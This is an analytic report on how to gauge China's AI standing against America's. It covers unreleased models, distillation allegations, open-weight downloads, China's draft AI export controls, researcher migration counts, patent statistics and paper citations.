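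By late 2026, the share of AI capability that published models don't reveal had probably grown. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The internal models' lead in months can't be estimated from the report, but it shows that even open commercial competition doesn't guarantee that a country's best models are released.

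Companies sometimes publish an unreleased model's work. The news site GeekRadar reported that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and that the main result has a computer-checked proof. A checked proof is hard-to-fake evidence of at least that much mathematical ability, but it doesn't show how many attempts the model needed or what else it can do.

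### Are there stronger Chinese models?

Every laboratory has some unreleased models, if only because it tests them before release. Analysts need to know whether China's unreleased models are merely its laboratories' next products or something much stronger.

Outsiders can use closed models over the internet but can't inspect their weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and that Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3 Max. Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish more weights, but its managers wanted the revenue from selling access, so commercial motives are enough to explain some of the secrecy.

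There are some hints of stronger unreleased models. Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a July 2026 Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the talks are weak evidence, because officials would want a rule to cover future models whether or not the current unreleased ones were impressive.

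Evidence about AI hacking skills suggests that Chinese companies were not hiding a large lead. In July the newsletter AI Under Heaven mentioned estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months from a model like Mythos, which implied that none had built one yet. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. If this is right, a Chinese company openly released the capability its government had most reason to keep secret.

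Chinese executives also say they are behind. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's compute and was two years behind, according to a leaked transcript. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Zhipu, said in January that the gap in models and compute may not have narrowed at all. Liang's 5 percent looks too low. Epoch AI's October estimates put China's share of compute at 10 percent and America's at 72 percent, which would give China about 14 percent as much as America. An executive raising money for chips also has reason to stress their scarcity, and neither man would necessarily know about a secret military project.

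Compute sets a rough limit on such a project. Cunningham estimated that LongCat's training run would take 33 days on 50,000 Chinese chips. A run ten times as large would take about 11 months on the same chips, or 33 days on ten times as many. Better chips or methods would shorten the run, but a company training a model in secret would still have less compute for its public models, which might fall behind.

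The evidence favors an ordinary backlog of unreleased models over a large secret lead. Specialized versions of published models are more likely than such a lead. Cheung and Wang explain that having the weights lets Chinese government and military users run a model offline and train it further on classified data. A version trained on military plans or network maps might be no better at mathematics than the published model but much more useful to an army, and tests of the published model would not show this.

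### Distillation

Companies routinely distill their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model on a larger one's answers. The dispute is about distilling another company's model in violation of that company's terms of service.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By Anthropic's account, the number of exchanges differed greatly among the three companies. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month, according to The Next Web.

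| Company | Exchanges alleged | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 79% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1% |

These figures come from VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, which also reports that Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment patterns and information about individual researchers. Anthropic is in a good position to see such activity, but outsiders can't check its records. The company also favors tighter export controls, and the accusations support the case for them.

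According to Asia Times, White House science director Michael Kratsios wrote in an April 23 memorandum that groups based mainly in China were distilling American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill that would require assessments of such activity and a public list of those responsible, and would allow the government to sanction them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

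A model's own output can provide evidence of distillation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes like Claude Fable. But the web is full of Claude's answers, so a model could pick up the name without deliberate distillation. Suppose K3 would call itself Claude with 60 percent probability if Moonshot had distilled Claude heavily, and 20 percent if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise an even chance of heavy distillation to 75 percent. The resemblance to Fable is stronger evidence if earlier Claude models don't write the same way, because Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when K3 appeared and its answers had little time to spread across the web.

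China's commerce ministry replied on July 27 that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence". In CSET's translation, the ministry also argued that Chinese models appear extremely soon after American ones, that some of them lead the world, and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. A short gap between releases leaves less time to collect a model's answers and train on them, but a company that relied on distillation would also tend to release its models soon after the ones it distilled. Distillation by American companies, even if it happened, wouldn't show that Chinese companies don't do it.

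### What distillation can and cannot copy

A distilled model shows a country's current AI capability as well as any other model does. If K3 can write a working program, China has a model that can write it, even if K3 learned how from Claude. But an analyst who treats K3 as proof that Moonshot could have reached the same level alone will overestimate China's capacity to make the next model.

If the average exchange had 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent of the 35 trillion that Meituan reported for LongCat. A company therefore still needs the chips, text and skill for the main stage of training. Good examples matter most in the later stages, which use far less text and teach a model to reason, use tools and carry out long tasks.

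Kratsios told government departments that distilled models could seem comparable to the originals "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also said they didn't match the originals' full performance. Testers can look for this pattern by checking a model on unusual tasks as well as popular ones. Weak results on the unusual tasks would fit distillation, but also ordinary training aimed at popular benchmarks.

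A laboratory can't distill a model it can't query. Chinese companies had no general access to Mythos Preview, although they could try to reach Fable 5 from June. If American companies keep their best models for internal use, distillation from public models will leave Chinese companies further behind the true American frontier.

Nobody knows how much distillation has shortened China's lag. In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By this estimate, distillation has cut the lag in half. Anthropic would benefit if Washington accepted the estimate. If American companies block most distillation and the lag hardly changes over the next year, the estimate overstated the effect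 of distillation.

### Downloads measure use

Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad. According to Cheung and Wang, developers downloaded them more than American open models for the first time in 2025 and had made more than 100,000 new versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Singapore's national AI program built one of its models on Qwen.

These figures are evidence of adoption, not of how good China's best model is. The comparison excludes the strongest American models because nobody can download them. Small models also attract many users who lack the hardware for large ones. K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so it could have far fewer downloads than a much weaker model.

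Download counts can understate or overstate how much a model is used. A company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, or set up its servers to download the same file every time they restart. A promoter could also easily inflate the count with a program that requests the file repeatedly. The House committee found much American use of Chinese models hard to track because a developer can rename a model and build it into another product.

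A country could lead in model downloads for years while its best model stayed six months behind the leading one. Adoption still matters for other questions, such as how dependent foreign companies have become on Chinese technology. It may also help Chinese developers improve their models, because users find faults and publish improvements.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the draft would ban the export of large models trained on what the government calls "core data". It would also restrict exports of a large model's core technology, requiring a license, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

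- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

LongCat, with 1.6 trillion weights and 10²⁵ training operations, is below the first two limits, which are on operations and weights respectively. A model with 48 billion active weights would need about 347 trillion training tokens to reach the operations limit. A developer would find it hard to cheat on the weights limit because outsiders can count a published model's weights, but it could understate its training tokens to appear to stay below the operations limit.

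The Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), lists how several leading models compare with the limit on size.

| Model | Total weights | Published weights? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion | Yes | Exempt, because already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion | Yes, in an open version | Open version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | No | Public-domain exemption does not apply |
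| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes | In the top ten, but exempt because already public |

China's draft export controls would not affect most current releases. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and websites, because that doesn't count as an export. New open-source technology would get an automatic license, though its developer would have to report it. According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to publish models and license them abroad. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became public around the same time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

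The proposal could still change what outsiders see, because automatic licensing gives Beijing a reporting system that it could later make stricter. Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, has proposed security reviews for frontier models and little or no publication of the most sensitive ones. The draft also restricts AI techniques for finding software flaws and bans the export of techniques for generating malicious code. If the ministries apply these rules to general-purpose models, companies might remove hacking skills from the models before publishing them. Published Chinese models would then fall behind on hacking tests while still improving in mathematics and programming, even if the companies' internal versions were improving at all three.

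### If the releases stop

If Chinese open-weight releases suddenly ended, analysts would be in the position of Georgy Flyorov, the Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had disappeared from the journals and inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. But an AI company has many more innocent reasons to stop publishing than nuclear physicists had. The details of how the releases stopped would help analysts judge whether the reason was innocent.

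| What outsiders see | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| One company stops publishing weights but sells access to new models | It wants more revenue |
| Several companies do this within a few weeks | A government limit on publishing weights |
| One company releases nothing new in any form | Delays or a shortage of chips |
| New models improve at everything except hacking | Controls on hacking skills, or concealment |
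| All leading companies end foreign access at once | A government order |

Beijing might order a halt to model publication because it wanted to keep ordinary technology from competitors or retaliate for American sanctions, so even a government order would not prove that China had made a breakthrough. Suppose analysts give a 10 percent chance that China has a secret model far ahead of its public ones. If a general halt would be 60 percent likely with such a model and 20 percent likely without one, the likelihood ratio is 3, and observing a halt raises the chance to 25 percent. That increase is a good reason to investigate further, but an innocent explanation would still be more likely.

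If companies stopped publishing weights but kept selling access, testers could still measure their models' scores. They could no longer count the weights, look for hidden skills by retraining the models, or make sure they were testing the same version as everyone else. If foreign access ended too, the last published model would still show a minimum level of capability, but that minimum would become more outdated every month. Analysts would then have to rely more on the inputs to the models, including the people who make them.

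## Where AI researchers train, work and move

AI researchers put their names and employers on their papers, and many post their degrees on LinkedIn or a personal website. An analyst can therefore estimate a country's share of the world's leading researchers without its government's help, by looking up where researchers with papers at a leading conference studied and where they work.

### Counting conference authors

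The Global AI Talent Tracker is the model for these counts. MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, launched it in 2020, and it ended when MacroPolo closed. Its researchers picked 175 papers at random from the 1,428 that NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, accepted in 2019, and traced their 675 authors. They used the country of an author's first degree as a rough guide to origin, and the country of the employer's headquarters as the place of work. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) applied the method to 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors.

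| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | About 5,300 |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Share of those authors who work for Chinese institutions | 37% | 58% | 68% |
| All authors who work for Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| All authors who work for American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |

China's share of all authors more than tripled in six years because a larger proportion of authors started in China and a larger proportion of those authors work for Chinese institutions. Both proportions rose by a factor of about 1.8.

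America's share of NeurIPS author credits fell between 2019 and 2025, but its number of credits rose from about 3,200 to about 11,000. Chinese institutions went from about 600 credits to 13,000. These estimates use the average number of authors per paper, which was 3.9 in the 2019 sample and about 6.6 in 2025, giving about 5,500 and 35,000 credits for the whole conference. MacroPolo treated NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers because the conference accepts about that share of papers. But after such growth, an author in 2025 may be less exceptional than one in 2019.

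The method also counts every coauthor equally, so it overstates China's share if Chinese papers tend to have more authors than American ones. This can't explain all of China's rise, though, because The Economist found that in 2025, for the first time, more papers had lead authors in China than in either America or Europe.

China's five-point lead over the United States is less certain than its rise. If the 4,000 authors had been sampled independently, the margin of error on that lead would be about 2.6 points. But coauthors often work in the same place. If each paper counts as a single observation, the margin grows to about 6.6 points, which is more than the lead. The true margin is between these two figures.

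The Economist projects that by 2028 top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one. Repeating the changes from 2022 to 2025 supports this, giving China about 46 percent of top researchers and America 22 percent. The projection assumes that Chinese researchers keep submitting papers to NeurIPS. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes a member of the 2026 conference's organizing committee, writing on a Chinese social network, as saying that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". If many Chinese researchers submitted to other conferences instead, China's measured share would fall even if none of them had changed jobs.

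Broader counts can also mislead because of whom they include or leave out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, the most of any country in its data, which exclude China. According to The Economist, the data firm Digital Science found that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, but students make up 47 percent of China's total, compared with about 30 percent of the West's.

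### DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the careers of the 223 people credited in DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a publication database that records the institutions each author has listed over time, and found career records for 201 people. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had listed only Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24 percent) had listed an American institution at some point, and 31 of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

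In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, which had published the study, extended it to seven papers and 356 authors. The result hardly changed: of the 271 authors with known careers, 145, or 53.5 percent, had only Chinese affiliations, and 80 had American affiliations. But the number of authors without a career record had grown from 22 to 85. The share of all authors with only Chinese affiliations could therefore be anywhere from 41 percent, if none of those 85 had worked only in China, to 65 percent, if all of them had. The true share is probably closer to 65 percent, because authors missing from the 2025 data had published little and were probably junior staff.

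The career records contain errors. A database can merge people who share a name, especially when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a cancer center, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although his known career has been in China. Such mistakes give foreign ties to people who have none. OpenAlex can also miss real ties, because it doesn't show time spent earning an American degree if the person published nothing there.

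The update allows a rough check on the size of these errors. Zegart and Johnston had identified 31 people who contributed to all five papers, and the update lists 31 who contributed to all seven. These should be the same people, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. Yet the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10. Four of them are unlikely to have taken posts abroad that year while working for DeepSeek, so a better explanation is that the database changed or that the researchers used it differently.

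The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree, but the R1 paper names only 18 core contributors among 194 people. These data aren't enough to show that R1 was the work of a team "entirely educated in China", as Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes it.

### Chinese researchers in America

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, revisited MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral jobs.

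With a sample of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 92 percent. A Georgetown study, described in The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, found that nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed at least five years, and that older rate falls within the interval. So worsening relations between the two countries had not produced a mass return among established researchers. However, the study classifies companies by headquarters, so a researcher who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed.

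### Why the two studies differ

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then loses them, while Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that it keeps nearly all of them. Both sets of numbers can be right because Zegart and Johnston traced the past careers of people who work for a Chinese company, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed people in America to see where they went later.

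Career data on DeepSeek's authors can't show how well America retains Chinese researchers, because almost everyone who stayed in America is missing from the sample. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to America and 100 return, while another 300 never leave China. If a Chinese company hires at random from the 400 in China, about a quarter of its staff will be returnees from America, even though 900 of the 1,000 who went there stayed. The data are much better evidence that a Chinese company can staff a leading laboratory mainly with people who trained at home.

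The 2019 sample also contains only people who had already reached America, so it can't show whether younger researchers still want to go. Other data suggest that fewer do. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the last year alone. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025, according to The Economist. That share could rise further as today's students finish, since researchers who go home often do so only years after their studies, according to the website China AI Atlas. Most likely, America has kept the Chinese researchers who settled there before 2020 but is attracting fewer new ones.

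### From talent to capability

Conference authors are a poor sample of the people who build frontier models. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model credits 197 people, 148 of them purely for research and engineering. Even if all 148 had published at NeurIPS in 2025, they would have made up about 0.4 percent of the author credits, so a country could gain or lose a frontier laboratory without a visible change in the conference count.

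Laboratory staff also have different backgrounds from conference authors. About 35 percent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China. When The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model, only 15 percent had any degree from a Chinese institution. The share is lower partly because OpenAI's list includes marketing, design and management staff. At Meta's new "superintelligence lab", however, half the researchers were from China, according to a leaked list.

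Advocates of better tracking want to know what researchers do as well as how many there are. *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), singles out four roles: scientists who have new ideas, engineers who build the software to test them, engineers who keep huge clusters of chips running, and engineers who turn models into products. Conference papers mostly reveal the scientists. Keeping 50,000 chips working together on one training run seldom leads to a NeurIPS paper, and ARI found little usable data on how many data center or product engineers each country has.

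Citation counts are no better at identifying these skills. The median DeepSeek author in the 2025 study had 249 citations, and the median author credited for OpenAI's o1 model had 338. This is evidence against the popular story that DeepSeek's staff were novices, though counting researchers with the same name as one person may have raised DeepSeek's figure. It is very weak evidence of which team can train the better model.

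Researchers also need chips to run experiments. America has roughly seven times as much compute as China and, judging by the 2025 conference shares, about eight times as much per top researcher. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad narrow the gap, and many chips in both countries serve customers instead of researchers. Still, Chinese researchers will often have to wait longer to test an idea, or test it on a smaller model. A country that doubled its researchers without adding chips would run far fewer than twice as many experiments.

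A few people who move can matter more than thousands who stay, because they take unpublished knowledge with them, including which approaches their old laboratory tried and abandoned. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left America for China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. His move changed the count of Chinese researchers at American institutions by 1 percent. Of the ten, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Totals don't show what researchers do after they move, so an analyst should also follow a few hundred key people by name.

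### Hiding people

A company can hide a researcher by leaving the name off its papers. DeepSeek's first paper listed 53 people from its business, compliance, data annotation and design teams as contributors but not as authors, and 40 of them appeared as authors on later papers. DeepSeek probably wasn't trying to hide them, since it published their names, but the case shows how freely a developer can decide whom to credit. Staff can also delete their LinkedIn profiles, which the trackers depend on.

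It is harder to hide researchers who already have a reputation. If 30 well-known specialists in training large models stopped publishing within a few months, other researchers would notice, as Flyorov noticed the missing fission papers. But many leading researchers have already stopped publishing for commercial reasons. The Economist points out that America's best increasingly work in secretive laboratories, while China's preference for open models may encourage its researchers to publish. The conference count may therefore understate American talent more than Chinese talent, even if neither government is hiding researchers.

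China has also begun to restrict its researchers' travel. Since early 2026, top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg reports summarized by InternetUA (*Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Another summary, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), notes that this is not a blanket ban and that it's unclear whether the rule covers every restricted person's family. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but the wider legal change is public. Regulations in force since September 15 let the government stop citizens from leaving if they break export control rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological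 security.

These limits make Chinese researchers harder to assess, because foreigners meet fewer of them at conferences and have fewer chances to hire them. They also make the share of researchers who stay in China a less reliable indicator. Until 2026, a researcher's decision to stay was some evidence that China offered good work. If leaving requires permission, a high share may show only that officials refused to let researchers leave.

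But the limits themselves are fairly good evidence that Beijing values these people. It imposes them even though they hurt China, since ambitious researchers may decide to emigrate early in their careers, before they become valuable enough to restrict. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from the names on the list which companies Beijing considers most important. The list wouldn't prove that those companies have a secret breakthrough, because a government afraid of losing ordinary commercial talent might impose the same rules. InternetUA reports that officials became more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

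### Inflating the count

Governments can raise their talent figures by paying researchers to join recruitment programs. The Economist reports that China's Qiming Plan offers researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. ARI describes the earlier Thousand Talents Program and its successors as recruiting hundreds of top researchers a year, with signing bonuses that can exceed $400,000. A recruit who moves to China and works there full time is a real gain, but China's count can also include professors who keep a job in America, accept a part-time title at a Chinese university and may add very little.

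The counting rule determines how much a nominal post inflates a country's figures. Suppose a sample has 80 researchers in America and 20 in China, and ten of those in America accept nominal Chinese posts. If every affiliation counts, China's total rises from 20 to 30 although nobody has moved. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this by assigning each person to one main institution, based on the affiliation on new papers and, where there were two, the person's own website. In its publication count, Stanford HAI credits a paper once to every country its authors list, so a single nominal post can add a whole paper to a country's total.

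Promotion rules can have a similar effect even when no one is trying to deceive foreigners. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, as The Economist notes, so they have more reason to submit to NeurIPS than engineers at an American company that would rather they didn't publish.

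## Patents and research papers

Patents and papers record what a country's researchers have produced, and China leads in both. According to Stanford HAI, China accounted for 74 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12 percent. But Stanford HAI also counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China.

### What a patent count counts

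A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention in one country for a limited time, in exchange for a public description. The inventor files an application, and an examiner grants or refuses it. Someone who wants protection in five countries has to file in all five, so analysts often group the documents for one invention into a family and count the family once.

Analysts also have to assign each patent to a country. If an engineer in Beijing invents something for Microsoft, and Microsoft files for a patent in the United States, a count by patent office or applicant credits the invention to the United States, while a count by inventor credits it to China. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026) assigns each patent family to the place where the applicant first filed. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations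 agency for intellectual property, uses the inventor's location. The choice matters because American owners received only 47 percent of the patents that the US office granted in 2024, in all fields, according to NCSES, the US government's center for science statistics.

No patent office has an official category for AI, so researchers train software to recognize AI patents. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, report that only 40.5 percent of the patents flagged by the US office's software were really about AI (its precision), and that it found only 37.5 percent of the real ones (its recall). The number it flags is

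patents flagged = true number × recall ÷ precision ≈ 0.93 × true number.

The total would therefore be only 7 percent too low, even though most of the patents on the list would not belong there. An analyst could get a reasonable national total from the list, but would get a very misleading idea of which companies hold the patents.

Fang and colleagues built a better classifier, and Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More from America* gives their figures for 2023. Those figures are much higher than other counts, including an earlier one in NSF's *Global competitors outpace U.S. in patents*.

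| Source | What it counts | China | United States | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Grants in 2022, by inventor's address | 40,000 | 9,000 | 4.4 times |
| Fang and colleagues | Grants in 2023, by patent office | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 times |
| Stanford HAI | Grants in 2024 | 98,000 | 15,900 | 6.2 times |

The American figure varies fivefold between these sources, so comparing China's number from one with America's from another would be meaningless.

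### How China's lead changes with the measure

China's lead over the United States is smaller in patent grants than in patent applications. Tech Monitor published figures from the data company GlobalData that show 264,843 Chinese patent publications and 71,630 American ones in the year to May 2026. China had 0.41 grants per application and the United States had 0.79. If the publication totals include both applications and grants, China had about 4.7 times as many applications as the United States but only about 2.5 times as many grants.

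Some of this difference comes from the growth in China's applications, because each year's grants are for applications from earlier years. If an office grants 60 percent of applications after two years, and applications grow by 20 percent a year, its grants in any year will equal about 42 percent of that year's applications (0.6 ÷ 1.2² ≈ 0.42). China's low ratio is therefore weaker evidence of poor quality than it looks.

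Filing abroad costs more, so companies tend to do it only for inventions they consider valuable. WIPO found that 3,297 of the generative AI patent families published in 2025, about 9 percent, had been published in two or more jurisdictions. Chinese inventors produced at least 24,000 of that year's families. Even if all 3,297 international families were Chinese, they would make up no more than 14 percent of China's total. Some of the others will be published abroad later, since applicants often file at home first.

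Counts described as "international patents" can include inventions patented in only one country. AAU, an association of American research universities, wrote in a summary of the NCSES figures that inventors in China received the most international patents in AI. But according to the notes to the NCSES charts, the figures count patent families granted at any patent office in the database, which would include inventions patented only in China.

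Ranking countries by citations to their AI patents, rather than by the number of patents granted, reverses their order. Analysts treat a citation from a later patent as a sign that the earlier invention was useful. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) compares grants and citations in one dataset of AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023, and assigns each patent to the applicant's country.

| Measure | China | United States | Leader |
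|---|---|---|---|
| Patents granted | 220,463 | 80,371 | China, 2.7 times |
| Citations received | 651,202 | 1,147,971 | United States, 1.8 times |
| Citations received from other countries | 60,585 | 388,655 | United States, 6.4 times |

About 91 percent of the citations to Chinese patents came from other Chinese patents, while the equivalent domestic share for American patents was 66 percent. The volume of Chinese patenting explains only part of the Chinese share. Chinese patents made about 38 percent of the citations exchanged among the five largest patenting economies, so the share would have been close to that without any preference for domestic work. Language is one innocent reason for the preference, and inventors also tend to know their neighbors' work best.

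About 17 percent of the citations that Chinese patents made within this group went to American patents, while 3 percent of American citations went to Chinese ones. Stanford HAI describes the imbalance the other way around, but Fang and colleagues also found that Chinese inventors rely more on American work than American inventors rely on Chinese work.

Raw citation counts understate the influence of China's patents because many are new and have had little time to be cited. NCSES corrects for age by calculating what share of each country's AI patent families are among the 1 percent most cited for their year. For American inventors, that share fell from 2.74 percent for 2010 to 1.73 percent for 2021, so their patents are still overrepresented among the most cited, but less than before.

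### Subsidies and targets

For years, Chinese local governments paid people to file patents, and many officials and universities had numerical targets. Suppose a patent costs $1,000 to obtain and its owner expects to earn $400 from it. Nobody would file it without help, but an $800 subsidy turns the $600 loss into a $200 profit. An owner can also split one invention into several narrow patents and collect a subsidy for each.

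In January 2021, China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidizing patent applications by June and to phase out subsidies for granted patents by 2025. WIPO found that China's generative AI patent families grew by 64 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, so application subsidies probably do not explain most of that growth. Tax breaks and promotion rules that reward patents could still contribute.

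Researchers disagree about how much the older incentives damaged quality. ITIF, a Washington think tank, points out that private companies filed more than half of China's patents in critical technologies, while state-owned companies and the government filed only 4 percent. But private companies could also collect subsidies, and universities, which filed another 27 percent, had targets.

Fang and colleagues valued patents by how much a company's share price rose when it received one. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries, which Stanford SCCEI presents as evidence against the idea that China's patent boom has little economic value. The evidence is weaker than SCCEI suggests, because the study compares Chinese AI patents with other Chinese patents and would miss any inflation that affected both equally. The method also can't value university patents, since universities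 have no share price. For those, the better evidence is that private Chinese companies cite patents from universities and state-owned companies slightly more readily than they cite one another's.

Even if half of the 183,302 patents China granted in 2023 were worthless and all the American ones were valuable, China would still have 1.9 times as many valuable patents as the United States. The count is good evidence that a very large number of Chinese engineers are applying AI to practical problems, but much weaker evidence of the quality of China's best model.

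A single company can distort a country's count, even without subsidies. Japan's generative AI patent families rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, and WIPO attributes most of the increase to the investment company SoftBank, which published nearly 3,000 of them.

### Why patents miss frontier models

OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, according to WIPO. The Chinese insurer Ping An had 2,240 patent families in generative AI alone, and State Grid, China's main electricity company, had 1,144.

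WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on secrecy and speed. That makes sense for training methods, which leave few traces in a finished model. A patent owner would struggle to prove that a competitor had used such a method, but the competitor could learn how it works from the published patent.

Patents also appear too late. Offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing. Most broad tests put China four to eight months behind, which is less than half that delay. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted a surge of research that did not fully appear in the patent data until 2024 and 2025.

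The same algorithm may earn a patent in one country and not in another, because countries have different rules for software. American courts reject patents on abstract ideas that merely run on an ordinary computer, and the European Patent Office requires an invention to solve a technical problem. Secrecy laws also keep some military work out of patent counts. NCSES notes that American inventors can't get foreign patents on inventions with national security implications, so some international comparisons omit them.

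### Where patents are more useful

Patents are more informative about chips and chipmaking machines than about training methods. A competitor can buy a chip and take it apart, so secrecy protects a chip's design less well than it protects a training method. For the same reason, a patent owner has a better chance of proving that someone copied the design.

In 2022, American inventors received about 3,700 semiconductor patents from the US patent office, or 22 percent of the total, according to NCSES. Inventors in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and China together received 68 percent. The patent data also fit what analysts know about the industry, since Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have some of the world's leading manufacturers of chips, memory or chipmaking equipment. Inventors in those three countries were seeking protection in a demanding foreign market.

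The text of chip patents can be more useful than the number filed. If the Chinese memory maker CXMT filed a series of patents on bonding stacked memory dies, an analyst would learn which problem its engineers were working on, who they were and roughly when they started. The patents wouldn't show whether the process worked in a factory or what share of the memory stacks it ruined. A company could also file a few misleading patents cheaply, so an analyst should look for matching evidence, such as equipment purchases or new products.

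### Counting papers

Like Stanford HAI's count, the database that Our World in Data describes credits a paper to every country where one of its authors works.

Stanford HAI found about 258,000 English-language AI papers from 2024. China leads by volume, but its lead shrinks and then disappears as the measure becomes more selective.

| Measure, 2024 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers | 17.8% | 7.3% |
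| Share of citations to AI papers | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 41 | 46 |

The American total in the top 100 fell from 64 in 2021, while China's rose from 33. The top 100 is a very small sample, and its membership changes as papers collect citations. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* uses the most-cited tenth of papers and shows that China had already overtaken the United States by 2022. China therefore now leads in highly cited papers as well as in total papers, and the two countries are close in the top 100.

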